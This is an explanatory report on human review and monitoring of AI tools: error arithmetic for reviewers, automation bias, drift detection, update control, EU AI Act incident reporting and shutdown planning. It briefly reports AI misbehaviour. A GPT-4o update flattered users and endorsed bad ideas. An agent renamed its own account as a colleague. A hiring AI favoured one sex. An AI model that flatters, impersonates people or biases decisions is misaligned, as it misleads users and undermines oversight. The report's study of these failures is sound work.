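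In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested whether people notice such a bias. They asked 294 people to act as hiring managers and make 60 choices between two candidates, the first 20 alone, the next 20 with AI advice and the last 20 alone again. When the pair included a man and a woman, the AI consistently favoured one sex. When the candidates were comparably qualified, participants followed its advice 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only eight people noticed the gender bias. Participants who had seen the advice without explanations leaned the same way as the AI in their last 20 choices, so a biased tool may keep influencing recruiters after the employer stops using it.

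### When review adds errors

Reviewers correct some of a system's mistakes, but they also overrule some outputs that were right. Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w the share of its right outputs that they spoil. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the errors that reviewers leave in place, and the second is the new ones they make.

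At its first setting, the head-scan tool gets 2,000 of 20,000 scans wrong, so e is 10%. Suppose a reviewer glances at each scan and the tool's result, instead of reading every scan in full, and then accepts or reverses the result. If the reviewer corrects half the errors, 1,000 remain. Of the 18,000 right results, the reviewer wrongly reverses 360 if w is 2% and 1,080 if w is 6%. The table is based on the assumption that d and w are the same for scans with and without bleeding.

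| | Missed bleeds | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Review with w = 2% | 68 | 1,292 | 1,360 |
| Review with w = 6% | 104 | 1,976 | 2,080 |

A reviewer who catches half of the tool's mistakes can still leave patients slightly worse off by overriding correct results. Review reduces the number of errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × w, where e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the tool makes errors on 10% of scans and the reviewer corrects half of them, w must be below 5.6%. If a better version made errors on only 1% of scans and the reviewer still corrected half, w would have to be below about 0.5%. Review therefore gets harder to justify as systems improve, and reviewers also have fewer mistakes to keep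 them alert.

The mammogram experiment shows how easily human review can fail to reduce errors. The suggestions given to radiologists were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases. Very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions (d) and overruled 17.7% of the correct ones (w), which gives an error rate of 29% after review. The same calculation gives 38% for inexperienced radiologists, who would have made fewer errors on those cases by accepting every suggestion.

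How often staff agree with a system doesn't measure whether their review works, though managers often judge it that way. An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases, according to the European Union's data protection supervisor. Suppose a yes-or-no tool is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override 5% of its outputs. If every override corrects a mistake, the final error rate is 5%. If staff override at random, it is 14%, and if every override changes a right answer to a wrong one, it is 15%. To find out how many overrides are correct, the organisation needs a sample of cases whose true answers it knows.

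### Remedies that change how people review

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. The EU's supervisor reports that some radiology departments encourage this, and that it can reduce automation bias, though it takes time and suits urgent decisions less well. It also weakens the effect of good advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's, some of which contained planted errors. The experts agreed noticeably less with the planted errors than with the correct outputs, so they could often tell the difference. Yet they revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. People seem reluctant to change an answer they have already given, whatever the AI's answer is.

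Planting errors can also keep reviewers alert and show how many mistakes they catch. Airport security services do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether they spotted the weapon. The hospital could mix in old scans with confirmed bleeds and hide the marks. To estimate d to within 10 percentage points when it is near 50%, it would need about 96 such scans, or two a week for nearly a year. Some of the bleeds should be hard to spot. The *EduPanel* experts detected 55% of errors that were off by four points on the rating scale, but only 29% of those off by two. Someone must also remove each fake case from the queue before it delays a real patient or leads to treatment.

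Adding a second reviewer does not always help. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which doctors who received the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may therefore defer to it instead of to the tool, so the two should judge separately. The rule for settling disagreements also matters. Suppose two independent reviewers each correct 50% of the tool's errors and spoil 6% of its right outputs. If either can overrule the tool alone, the year's scans end with 2,595 errors, which is worse than no review. If both must agree to overrule it, the total is 1,565. Real reviewers find the same cases difficult, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

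There is less direct evidence for limiting reviewers' workload, but there are good reasons to do it. Clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications increase, and doctors performing colonoscopies respond less to computer prompts over a series of procedures, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. An organisation can limit the number of reviews per hour, give reviewers other work in between, and check whether anyone is approving files faster than a person could read them. It also has to protect staff from bad appraisals for overriding the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when to override the system and data on their own performance and possible biases.

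### Why explanations often fail

Explanations can make a reviewer's decisions worse, even though knowing why the tool marked a scan should help the reviewer judge whether the reason is good. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their accuracy dropped significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. Many explanations are approximations that other software calculates after the prediction. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods may give contradictory reasons for the same output. An explanation can therefore sound convincing whether or not the output is right.

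The EU's supervisor cites one study in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right, and another in which explanations increased it. In Kuhl and Bush's study, some participants saw explanations such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." When these participants later chose without the AI, they showed a new bias against the sex it had favoured.

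Making the output easy to check seems to help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor's court papers justify a ruling against someone who never answered the lawsuit. The assistant cited evidence for its findings, so reviewers could look at that evidence instead of weighing an argument. With the assistant, they were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. Accuracy improved mostly because a higher share of their positive findings was right, and there was no evidence that they missed more.

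The same reasoning may explain why medical AI has helped doctors more in some tasks than in others. Marks on a breast X-ray point to a spot that the radiologist can inspect at once, and in the Swedish screening trial radiologists who had them found more cancers with no loss of specificity. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, live prompts raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But when 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A doctor checking a full diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning, and many of these doctors evidently didn't adopt answers that were better than their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers this explanation as a hypothesis, since the trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little. GPT-4 is also an old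 model now, though a better one would only have widened the gap between the model's answers and those the doctors accepted.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A deployer can also reserve human review for the cases where it is most likely to help. Under the formula, review is worthwhile for a group of cases if the system's error rate in that group is above w/(d + w). When d is 50% and w is 6%, this threshold is 10.7%.

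Suppose the tool refers the 3,000 scans with scores closest to its threshold, and these contain 1,200 of its 2,000 errors, an error rate of 40%. The same reviewer, with d at 50% and w at 6%, corrects 600 errors and wrongly changes 108 right results. Those 108 new errors, the 600 the reviewer misses and the 800 in the 17,000 unreviewed scans make a total of 1,508. Reviewing every scan would leave 2,080 errors and take more than six times as many reviews.

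This remedy works only if the system reports low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. A network that has learned a shortcut, or that is given an unfamiliar kind of scan, can give wrong answers with high confidence, and these would reach patients unchecked. Staff should therefore also review a random sample of the cases that the tool does not refer. Even this would not be enough for the hospital, since some of the 800 errors would be missed bleeds. Referral suits uses where an unreviewed error can easily be put right, such as a benefit payment that the office can correct the following month.

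A system can also withhold its advice when that advice is more likely to mislead, so that the reviewer has to decide alone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which this reduced automation bias. This approach depends on the same ability to predict when the advice is wrong.

### Systems that take many steps

When an agent books travel or processes an insurance claim, the reviewer has to check a chain of actions instead of one output. If an agent takes 30 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, about 26% of its runs contain at least one mistake. A person who had to approve every step of 50 runs a day would face 1,500 approvals and soon stop reading them.

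Reading the record of an agent's actions afterwards is also hard. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people in each. The agent could browse the web and run code, and it listed its actions alongside screenshots. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The participant and agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. Participants found the records long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

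The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. A deployer may learn more from why people accepted wrong answers. They often said the agent had approached the task in a reasonable way, which is true of many wrong answers.

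A mistake may occur long before a reviewer sees the final result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model's analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The analysis covered only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents go wrong. But they suggest that an early check, by a person or by a separate model that looks for contradictory evidence, would catch more than a check at the end.

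A stop button, listed in Article 14 as a means of intervening, may also be of limited use by then, because halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Shutting the agent down would have left the account renamed. Restoring the agent's own state to the point before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs.

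Even a successful correction needs a follow-up. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) proposes a method for auditing clinical agents that checks whether the original error is gone at the next step and whether a new, unrelated danger appears within two steps. A correction can also go out of date. If a doctor tells the agent to give a drug and a later blood test rules that drug out, the agent may still follow the instruction.

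A deployer can have a person approve the plan before the agent starts, and then approve only irreversible actions, such as paying money, sending a letter or deleting a record. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time review may be infeasible where many agents interact. In that case, the deployer has to rely on limiting what the agents can access and do.

### Does a review requirement protect people or the tool?

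Ben Green of the University of Michigan, the best-known critic of oversight rules, surveyed 41 policies for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and identified two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight that the policies require. Second, if review doesn't work, a rule that permits an algorithm as long as a person reviews its outputs makes a bad algorithm acceptable without improving it. For example, an agency can answer criticism of a faulty benefits tool by pointing to the official who signs each refusal, and blame that official when a refusal is wrong.

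Individual reviewers are already exposed to that blame. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects right advice may be liable for ignoring available information. It also cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. A paper published by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) adds that most rules call for evaluating the algorithm's predictions in isolation, even though they require a human to make the final decision. A deployer could meet such rules without finding out how accurate the final decisions are.

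Green wants institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human review. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly recommends human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in that particular case.

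One reply is to design review on the assumption that reviewers will fail. The EU's supervisor describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux called institutionalised distrust. Organisations would rotate reviewers, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well the review works, and the people affected could go to court. Laux concedes that this would not make AI systems free of risk. It may also fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that this is a real danger, because the professionals in it put their company's interests first.

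Newer evidence, most of which came after Green's paper, also weakens his first claim as a general statement. The court-paper reviewers and the Swedish radiologists worked well with AI. Their success is compatible with his remedy, since an agency could submit that kind of evidence. But his rule would be a heavy burden for small uses. It also sets a higher standard for an official with an algorithm than for the same official without one, whose errors may never have been measured. And a person can sometimes recognise a case that the rules were not written for, which has some value even if it hardly changes the average error rate.

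The second claim is stronger. Review can't fix a tool whose inputs lack the information it needs, because the reviewer has nothing to check the output against. For a tool that works but makes mistakes, the value of review depends on how many errors reviewers correct and how many they add, and a deployer can measure both in a pilot. If the hospital found that radiologists missed more bleeds with the marks than without them, it could show the marks only after the radiologist has recorded a finding, or stop using the tool. Adding a second signature to each report would be a poor response.

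## Monitoring, updates, incidents and shutdown

A pilot tests one version of a tool, with one set of scanners and staff, over a few months. The hospital will use the head-scan tool for years. In that time, the hospital may replace a scanner, its patients may change and the vendor may send new software. The hospital monitors the tool to find out whether the results it relied on still hold. Software records what happens to each scan, someone compares the records with limits the hospital set beforehand, and a named person acts when a figure crosses a limit.

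### What to record

For each scan, the hospital should record the time, the scanner and its settings, the software version, the threshold, the tool's score, any mark it made, the radiologist's report and, once known, the true diagnosis. Most of this is available within minutes, so the team can see the same day how many scans the tool failed to process, whether the images or patients differ from earlier ones, what share of scans it marked and how many marks radiologists dismissed.

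It can take a long time to find out whether a tool's output was correct. If the tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the hospital may learn of it only when the patient comes back a week later. An employer may wait a year to see how a recruit performs.

Ardic and Dinc suggest using sudden shifts in a system's outputs, unusual patterns in its confidence, and clusters of clinician interventions as early warning signs. None of these measures accuracy directly. At the tool's first setting, 68% of marks are false alarms, so radiologists who check properly will dismiss about that share. If they began to dismiss 80%, the tool might be raising more false alarms, or they might have stopped trusting it. If they dismissed only 50%, the tool could have improved, or they could be checking less carefully.

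### Drift that the flag rate does not show

The differences that make one hospital's results a poor guide to another's can also develop over time within the same hospital.

| What changes | Example | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A new scanner produces grainier images | Scores shift within days |
| How common the condition is | A new trauma unit brings in more head injuries | More marks, and a larger share of them right |
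| What counts as a case | Radiologists start reporting tiny bleeds they used to ignore | More missed bleeds, while images and marks look normal |
| How people use the tool | Radiologists skim unmarked scans | Shorter reading times on those scans |

The flag rate, the share of scans that the tool marks, can stay the same while the tool misses more bleeds. Many teams would start with it because it takes no extra work to measure. At the first setting, the tool marks 2,800 of the year's 20,000 scans, or 14%. Suppose sensitivity falls to 80% and false alarms rise from 1,900 to 2,000. The tool now marks 800 scans with bleeding and 2,000 without, so the flag rate is still 14% even though the tool misses twice as many bleeds.

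Even if false alarms stayed at 1,900, the flag rate would fall only to 13.5%. In an average week of 385 scans, that means 52 flagged scans instead of 54, and chance alone moves the weekly count by about seven either way. The flag rate can also change while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, it would rise to 15.6% if bleeding rose to 7% of scans.

Comparing the marks with radiologists' reports has the advantage that every scan gets a report within hours, but the marks influence the reports. Suppose true sensitivity has fallen to 80%, so the tool marks 800 of 1,000 bleeds a year, and radiologists find every marked bleed. If they also find 95% of the 200 unmarked ones, the reports contain 990 bleeds and the tool's apparent sensitivity is 81%. If they skim and find only 52% of the unmarked ones, the reports contain 904 bleeds and the apparent sensitivity is 88%. The tool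 therefore appears more sensitive when radiologists read less carefully. To correct for this, the hospital needs some diagnoses that do not depend on the marks, from second readings by people who cannot see them or from what later happens to patients.

### How long a fall in sensitivity goes unnoticed

Suppose sensitivity falls overnight from 90% to 80%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of bleeds with independently confirmed diagnoses that it needs is about

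n = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. The hospital sees about 19 bleeds a week, so the delay depends on how many scans it checks.

| | Check every scan | Check one scan in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds that occur before the hospital has confirmed 69 | 69 | 690 |
| Delay | About 4 weeks | About 36 weeks |
| Extra bleeds left unmarked | 7 | 69 |

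At five minutes a reading, a second reading of every scan takes about 1,670 hours a year, and a second reading of one in ten takes 167. Checking only one in ten lets ten times as many bleeds go unmarked before anyone notices. The harm depends on how many of those bleeds radiologists still find. If they find 95%, three or four of the 69 patients leave without a diagnosis, compared with about 33 if they find only 52%.

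Smaller changes take longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 250 bleeds, which takes three months if the hospital checks every scan and two and a half years if it checks one in ten. A fall from 90% to 80% that affected only patients over the age of 80, who have 300 bleeds a year, would take 12 weeks to detect if the hospital checked every scan and more than two years if it checked one in ten.

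The hospital can shorten the delay without reading every scan twice by concentrating second readings on unmarked scans that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. It must also read a random sample of the rest and weight the results. It can also run a fixed set of old scans with known diagnoses through the tool every night. This reveals a change in the software within a day, but it won't detect problems with new scanners or new patients.

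The delay also affects how long the hospital should keep its logs. The AI Act requires it to keep them for at least six months, or about 26 weeks. If the hospital checked one scan in ten and deleted its logs after six months, it would lose the records from when the fall began before it detected the fall.

### Alarm limits and who may act on them

A limit is useful only if someone knows what to do when a figure crosses it. The hospital's limits might look like this.

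| Signal | Limit | Who acts | What they may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in a day | None at all | Radiologist on duty | Turn the tool off and read unaided |
| Marks in a week | Fewer than 34 or more than 74 | Lead radiologist | Check scanners, patients and software version; order more second readings |
| Share of a month's marks that radiologists dismiss | Below 59% or above 77% | Lead radiologist | Review a sample of cases with the radiologists |
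| Unmarked bleeds among 69 with independent diagnoses | 12 or more | Patient safety officer | Suspend the tool and call in the vendor |
| Serious harm after the tool and the radiologist both missed a bleed | One case | Medical director | Suspend the tool and start the incident procedure |

The weekly and monthly limits are three standard deviations above and below the expected figure, so results rarely cross them by chance. If the tool is working, a day without any marks should happen less than once in ten years, so the radiologist on duty need not wait for anyone's opinion before acting.

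The limit of 12 missed bleeds is a compromise between catching a fall in sensitivity and avoiding false alarms. If sensitivity is still 90%, the tool will miss 12 or more bleeds in a batch of 69 about 4% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, it will do so about 75% of the time. With a limit of 11, the hospital would catch the fall 84% of the time, but the false alarm rate would double to 8%. Even at 4%, a hospital that tested a new batch every four weeks would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The procedure should therefore allow a quick second look before staff conclude that the tool is broken, unless the possible harm is too great to wait.

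Published limits can be less reliable than they look. Ardic and Dinc give the example of a tool that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. They treat a positive predictive value of 75% to 85% as acceptable, and a value below 72% over at least 50 consecutive cases triggers an investigation. If those cases are 50 positive results, chance alone will trigger an investigation about 6% of the time when the true value is 80%, and about a quarter of the time when it is 75%. Ardic and Dinc advise reading limits together with confidence intervals and a minimum sample size, and a hospital that uses their limits should do the same.

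Many organisations seem to monitor their AI systems without a plan for responding to what they find. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, and that one found it unclear what the plan was when somebody detected an anomaly. Others worried about how to review logs without invading users' privacy, as a council would have to when tenants tell its chatbot about their debts. Another difficulty was that employers often don't know which AI services staff use through personal accounts, which lack this monitoring.

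The NIST document sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure still works, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. It records problems and expert opinion but does not recommend a method or set a limit. A deployer can use the six kinds as a checklist, which would show, for example, that the hospital's table has no row for security.

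### Controlling updates

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably one cause.

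A council chatbot running on that version could also have passed the council's accuracy test if the test contained only neutral questions. The fault would appear when a tenant wrote, "I'm sure I still qualify, don't I?" The council should include leading questions like this in its test set and rerun the whole set after every update.

Version pinning offers some protection by keeping the customer's software on one dated version of a model until the customer picks another or the supplier withdraws it. Pinning only delays updates, because suppliers retire old versions, and it can also delay improvements that would help users. It doesn't keep the chatbot's answers correct if the council changes its rules.

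Retesting takes less work than the original test because the deployer can run both versions on the same cases and examine only those where the results differ. Suppose the council runs its 300 questions on the old and new versions. The new version gets 20 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 5 right that the old one got wrong. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

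The hospital can do the same with its 385 archived bleeds. The new version might find 24 bleeds that the old one missed but miss 20 that the old one found, raising the total found from 347 to 351. Even though the total rose, a radiologist should look at those 20 before anyone approves the update. If 15 of them are thin layers along the inside of the skull, the hospital has a good reason to refuse it.

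After these tests, Ardic and Dinc would release an update to a small part of the service first, monitor it more closely than usual, and extend it only if the results stay within limits. They also want the hospital to decide beforehand which results would make it go back to the old version. The hospital can go back only if the vendor keeps the old version available, so the contract should require this.

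The contract should also require notice of changes. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. A deployer can ask for 60 days' notice of planned changes, a description of what changed, the new version's test results broken down by group, a chance to try it before the switch, and immediate notice of emergency fixes. A small council has little power to negotiate with a large model supplier, but it may be able to buy from a software company that accepts these terms and deals with the supplier itself.

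The AI Act supports such terms between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it. Article 25(4), as the European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026, requires them to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment also made breaching this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The article does not set a notice period, so the provider still has to ask for one.

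### Plans that regulators approve in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally needs a new review by the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, states the results each must achieve, and assesses the risks. For instance, a manufacturer could plan to retrain its tool on images from new scanners and release the updated version if sensitivity stayed above a stated level in every age group.

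Few manufacturers had such plans at first. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the FDA's public summaries for all 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found a plan in 28 of them (16.7%). Among the 125 radiology devices, 12% had one. A summary could omit a plan that exists. Plans may also be more common among later devices, because the FDA completed its detailed guidance only in December 2024.

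A plan matters most when a tool has already got worse and the manufacturer knows how to fix it. The median review for devices on the usual route took 151 days. If the head-scan tool's sensitivity had fallen to 80%, it would leave about 41 extra bleeds unmarked during a wait that long. With a plan, the manufacturer could release the fix as soon as it passed the agreed tests. But the FDA approves the procedure beforehand and does not review each new version, so the hospital's own retest becomes more important.

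Whether medical AI should change at all after approval is still disputed. A fixed model is easier to study, but an updated one may cope better with drift. Ardic and Dinc found little evidence comparing the long-term safety of the two. The FDA seems unsure how best to monitor devices in use. In September 2025 it requested comment from manufacturers, hospitals and the public on which measures they use, where they get the data and what prompts them to act. The request created no new duties.

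### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act divides monitoring between deployers and providers. Under Article 26, a deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to think that even following them may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must immediately report any serious incident it identifies, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use.

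Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a copy of the text, gives the outer time limits for reporting.

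| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law that protects individuals | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Because the reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, a hospital or employer that spends a week on internal meetings may use up half of the provider's time to report. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor that replaced a faulty version overnight without telling them could break this rule even if it meant well. The deployer should also save the logs, the input and the version number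 before anyone restarts the system.

For medical devices, the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights duties. If the head-scan tool leaves a bleed unmarked and the patient dies, the vendor reports the death under medical device law. A pattern of missing more bleeds in one ethnic group might reveal a breach that the AI Act does cover. Under the July amendment, providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model mostly report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

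It is unclear whether the provider's duties already apply. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 26 and the rules on which systems are high-risk, but not Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands, except for provisions with their own dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* accordingly lists both duties as in force since that date for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says that incident reporting starts only with the postponed duties, in December 2027 or August 2028.

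The literal text supports the earlier date. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply yet, so an authority would struggle to penalise anyone today. A provider that sets up its reporting procedure now loses little if the later date is correct.

Official guidance on reporting serious incidents is also late. The law required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In the draft, the European Commission (2025) says it wants to follow the OECD's international framework for incident reports wherever possible, which would help companies that report in several countries. The final version had not appeared by September 2026, according to the Future of Privacy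 Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a template, is due by 2 September 2027.

Incident reports catch obvious errors much better than gradual declines. A radiologist will probably report a tool that marks a knee scan. But if sensitivity falls by ten points, the 69 extra unmarked bleeds may look like ordinary misses, because they are spread over months and among many radiologists, and no single case will prove that anything changed. Appeals and complaints from affected people can add reports that staff would not make, but the hospital still depends on its sample of independent diagnoses to detect a gradual decline.

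### Stopping the system

A shutdown rule should answer these questions before anyone needs it:

- Which events require staff to stop the system, and which only permit it?
- Who on each shift can stop it without asking permission, and how?
- What happens to cases that the system has already processed but nobody has acted on?
- Whom must staff tell, and what records must they save?
- Who can restart the system, and after which tests?

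When a faulty tool is shut down, it is easy to overlook the patients it has already affected. If a hospital finds at noon that its tool for marking scans has been failing since midnight, turning it off protects only later patients. Someone also has to read the scans it left unmarked during those hours again.

When a tool gets worse, a hospital deciding whether to stop it should compare it with working without it. At 90% sensitivity, the possible gain of 45 bleeds a year outweighs the harm if skimming makes radiologists miss less than about 47% of the 95 unmarked bleeds they would find alone. At 80% sensitivity, the possible gain falls only to 40, but the number at risk rises to 190, so the tool does more harm than good once skimming makes radiologists miss more than 21%. A hospital that measured a 10% loss in its pilot could reasonably keep the tool on while the vendor looked for the fault.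 One that had never measured the loss should turn the tool off, because a two-week pause would lead to at most about two more missed bleeds.

The fallback procedure describes how staff do the work while the system is off. It needs enough detail for a night shift to follow, including which cases come first, how long people may have to wait, who provides extra staff and which paper forms or older software to use. The previous version of the system is sometimes a good fallback, though it may have the same fault.

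The head-scan tool is easy to replace, since a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Other organisations could lack the staff to work without their tools. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week, and its tool lets it pay 800 of them without further checks. If officials need 15 minutes to read a claim, stopping the tool adds 200 hours of work a week, enough for nearly six full-time officials. An office that has cut those jobs will hesitate to stop the tool even when it has good reason to. Breast screening could face the same problem. AI cut reading work by 44% in the Swedish trial, so a programme that cut its staff to match would have to do 79% more readings if it returned to the old method.

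An organisation can plan for this by keeping some reserve staff, agreeing to share staff with a neighbour, or deciding which work can wait. It should also rehearse shutting the tool down. If the hospital turns the tool off for one announced day every three months, it will learn whether the switch works, whether staff know the procedure and how much the queue grows.

### Whether staff can still do the work

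The fallback also depends on staff being as good at the task as they were before the system arrived. The best-known evidence that they may not be is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after AI became routine. Across 1,443 procedures, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval about 1.6 to 10.5). A drop that large within three months would be alarming if loss of skill caused all of it.

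Besides loss of skill and differences between the patients, there are other possible causes. Doctors may have worked faster on the procedures without AI. Those used to prompts may also have looked less hard when the prompts were missing. That change of habit might reverse within days, but those first days matter most for a fallback procedure.

The same worry has a longer history in aviation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This was also a small study,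 and pilots have regular simulator checks that most office workers and doctors do not. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a benefits official who has spent two years only approving scores will still know how to fill in the forms, but may be slower to notice that a claimant's documents contradict each other.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and it also lets the hospital measure the problem. Radiologists could work without the marks for one week in ten. To detect a fall in their unaided detection rate from 95% to 90%, with the same error rates as before, the hospital would need about 150 bleeds from those weeks, which would take a year and a half to collect. It can get an answer sooner by testing each radiologist once a year on old scans with known diagnoses.

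Trainees need separate attention because they may never learn to read scans unaided if they always work with the marks. The hospital could have them read their first few hundred scans without the marks, and introduce the marks only once their detection rate matches that of earlier trainees.

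## Notice, explanation and appeal

Staff who are out of practice may miss an error that the affected person would spot at once. A disability claimant knows whether the medical record behind a score is ten years old or belongs to someone else. To use that knowledge, the claimant has to know that the benefits office used a system, learn the main reasons for the result, correct wrong data, reach someone who can change the decision, and get an answer in time. Few people will appeal, even to a good panel, if the refusal letters never mention the score. Delay also matters, because correcting a record does little for someone who has already been evicted.

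### Automated decisions under EU privacy law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. The article is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

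In an earlier example, a recruiter had an assistant score 300 applications and interviewed the top ten. If nobody read the other 290, Article 22 of the GDPR probably covers those rejections, because the regulation's examples include online recruitment without human intervention.

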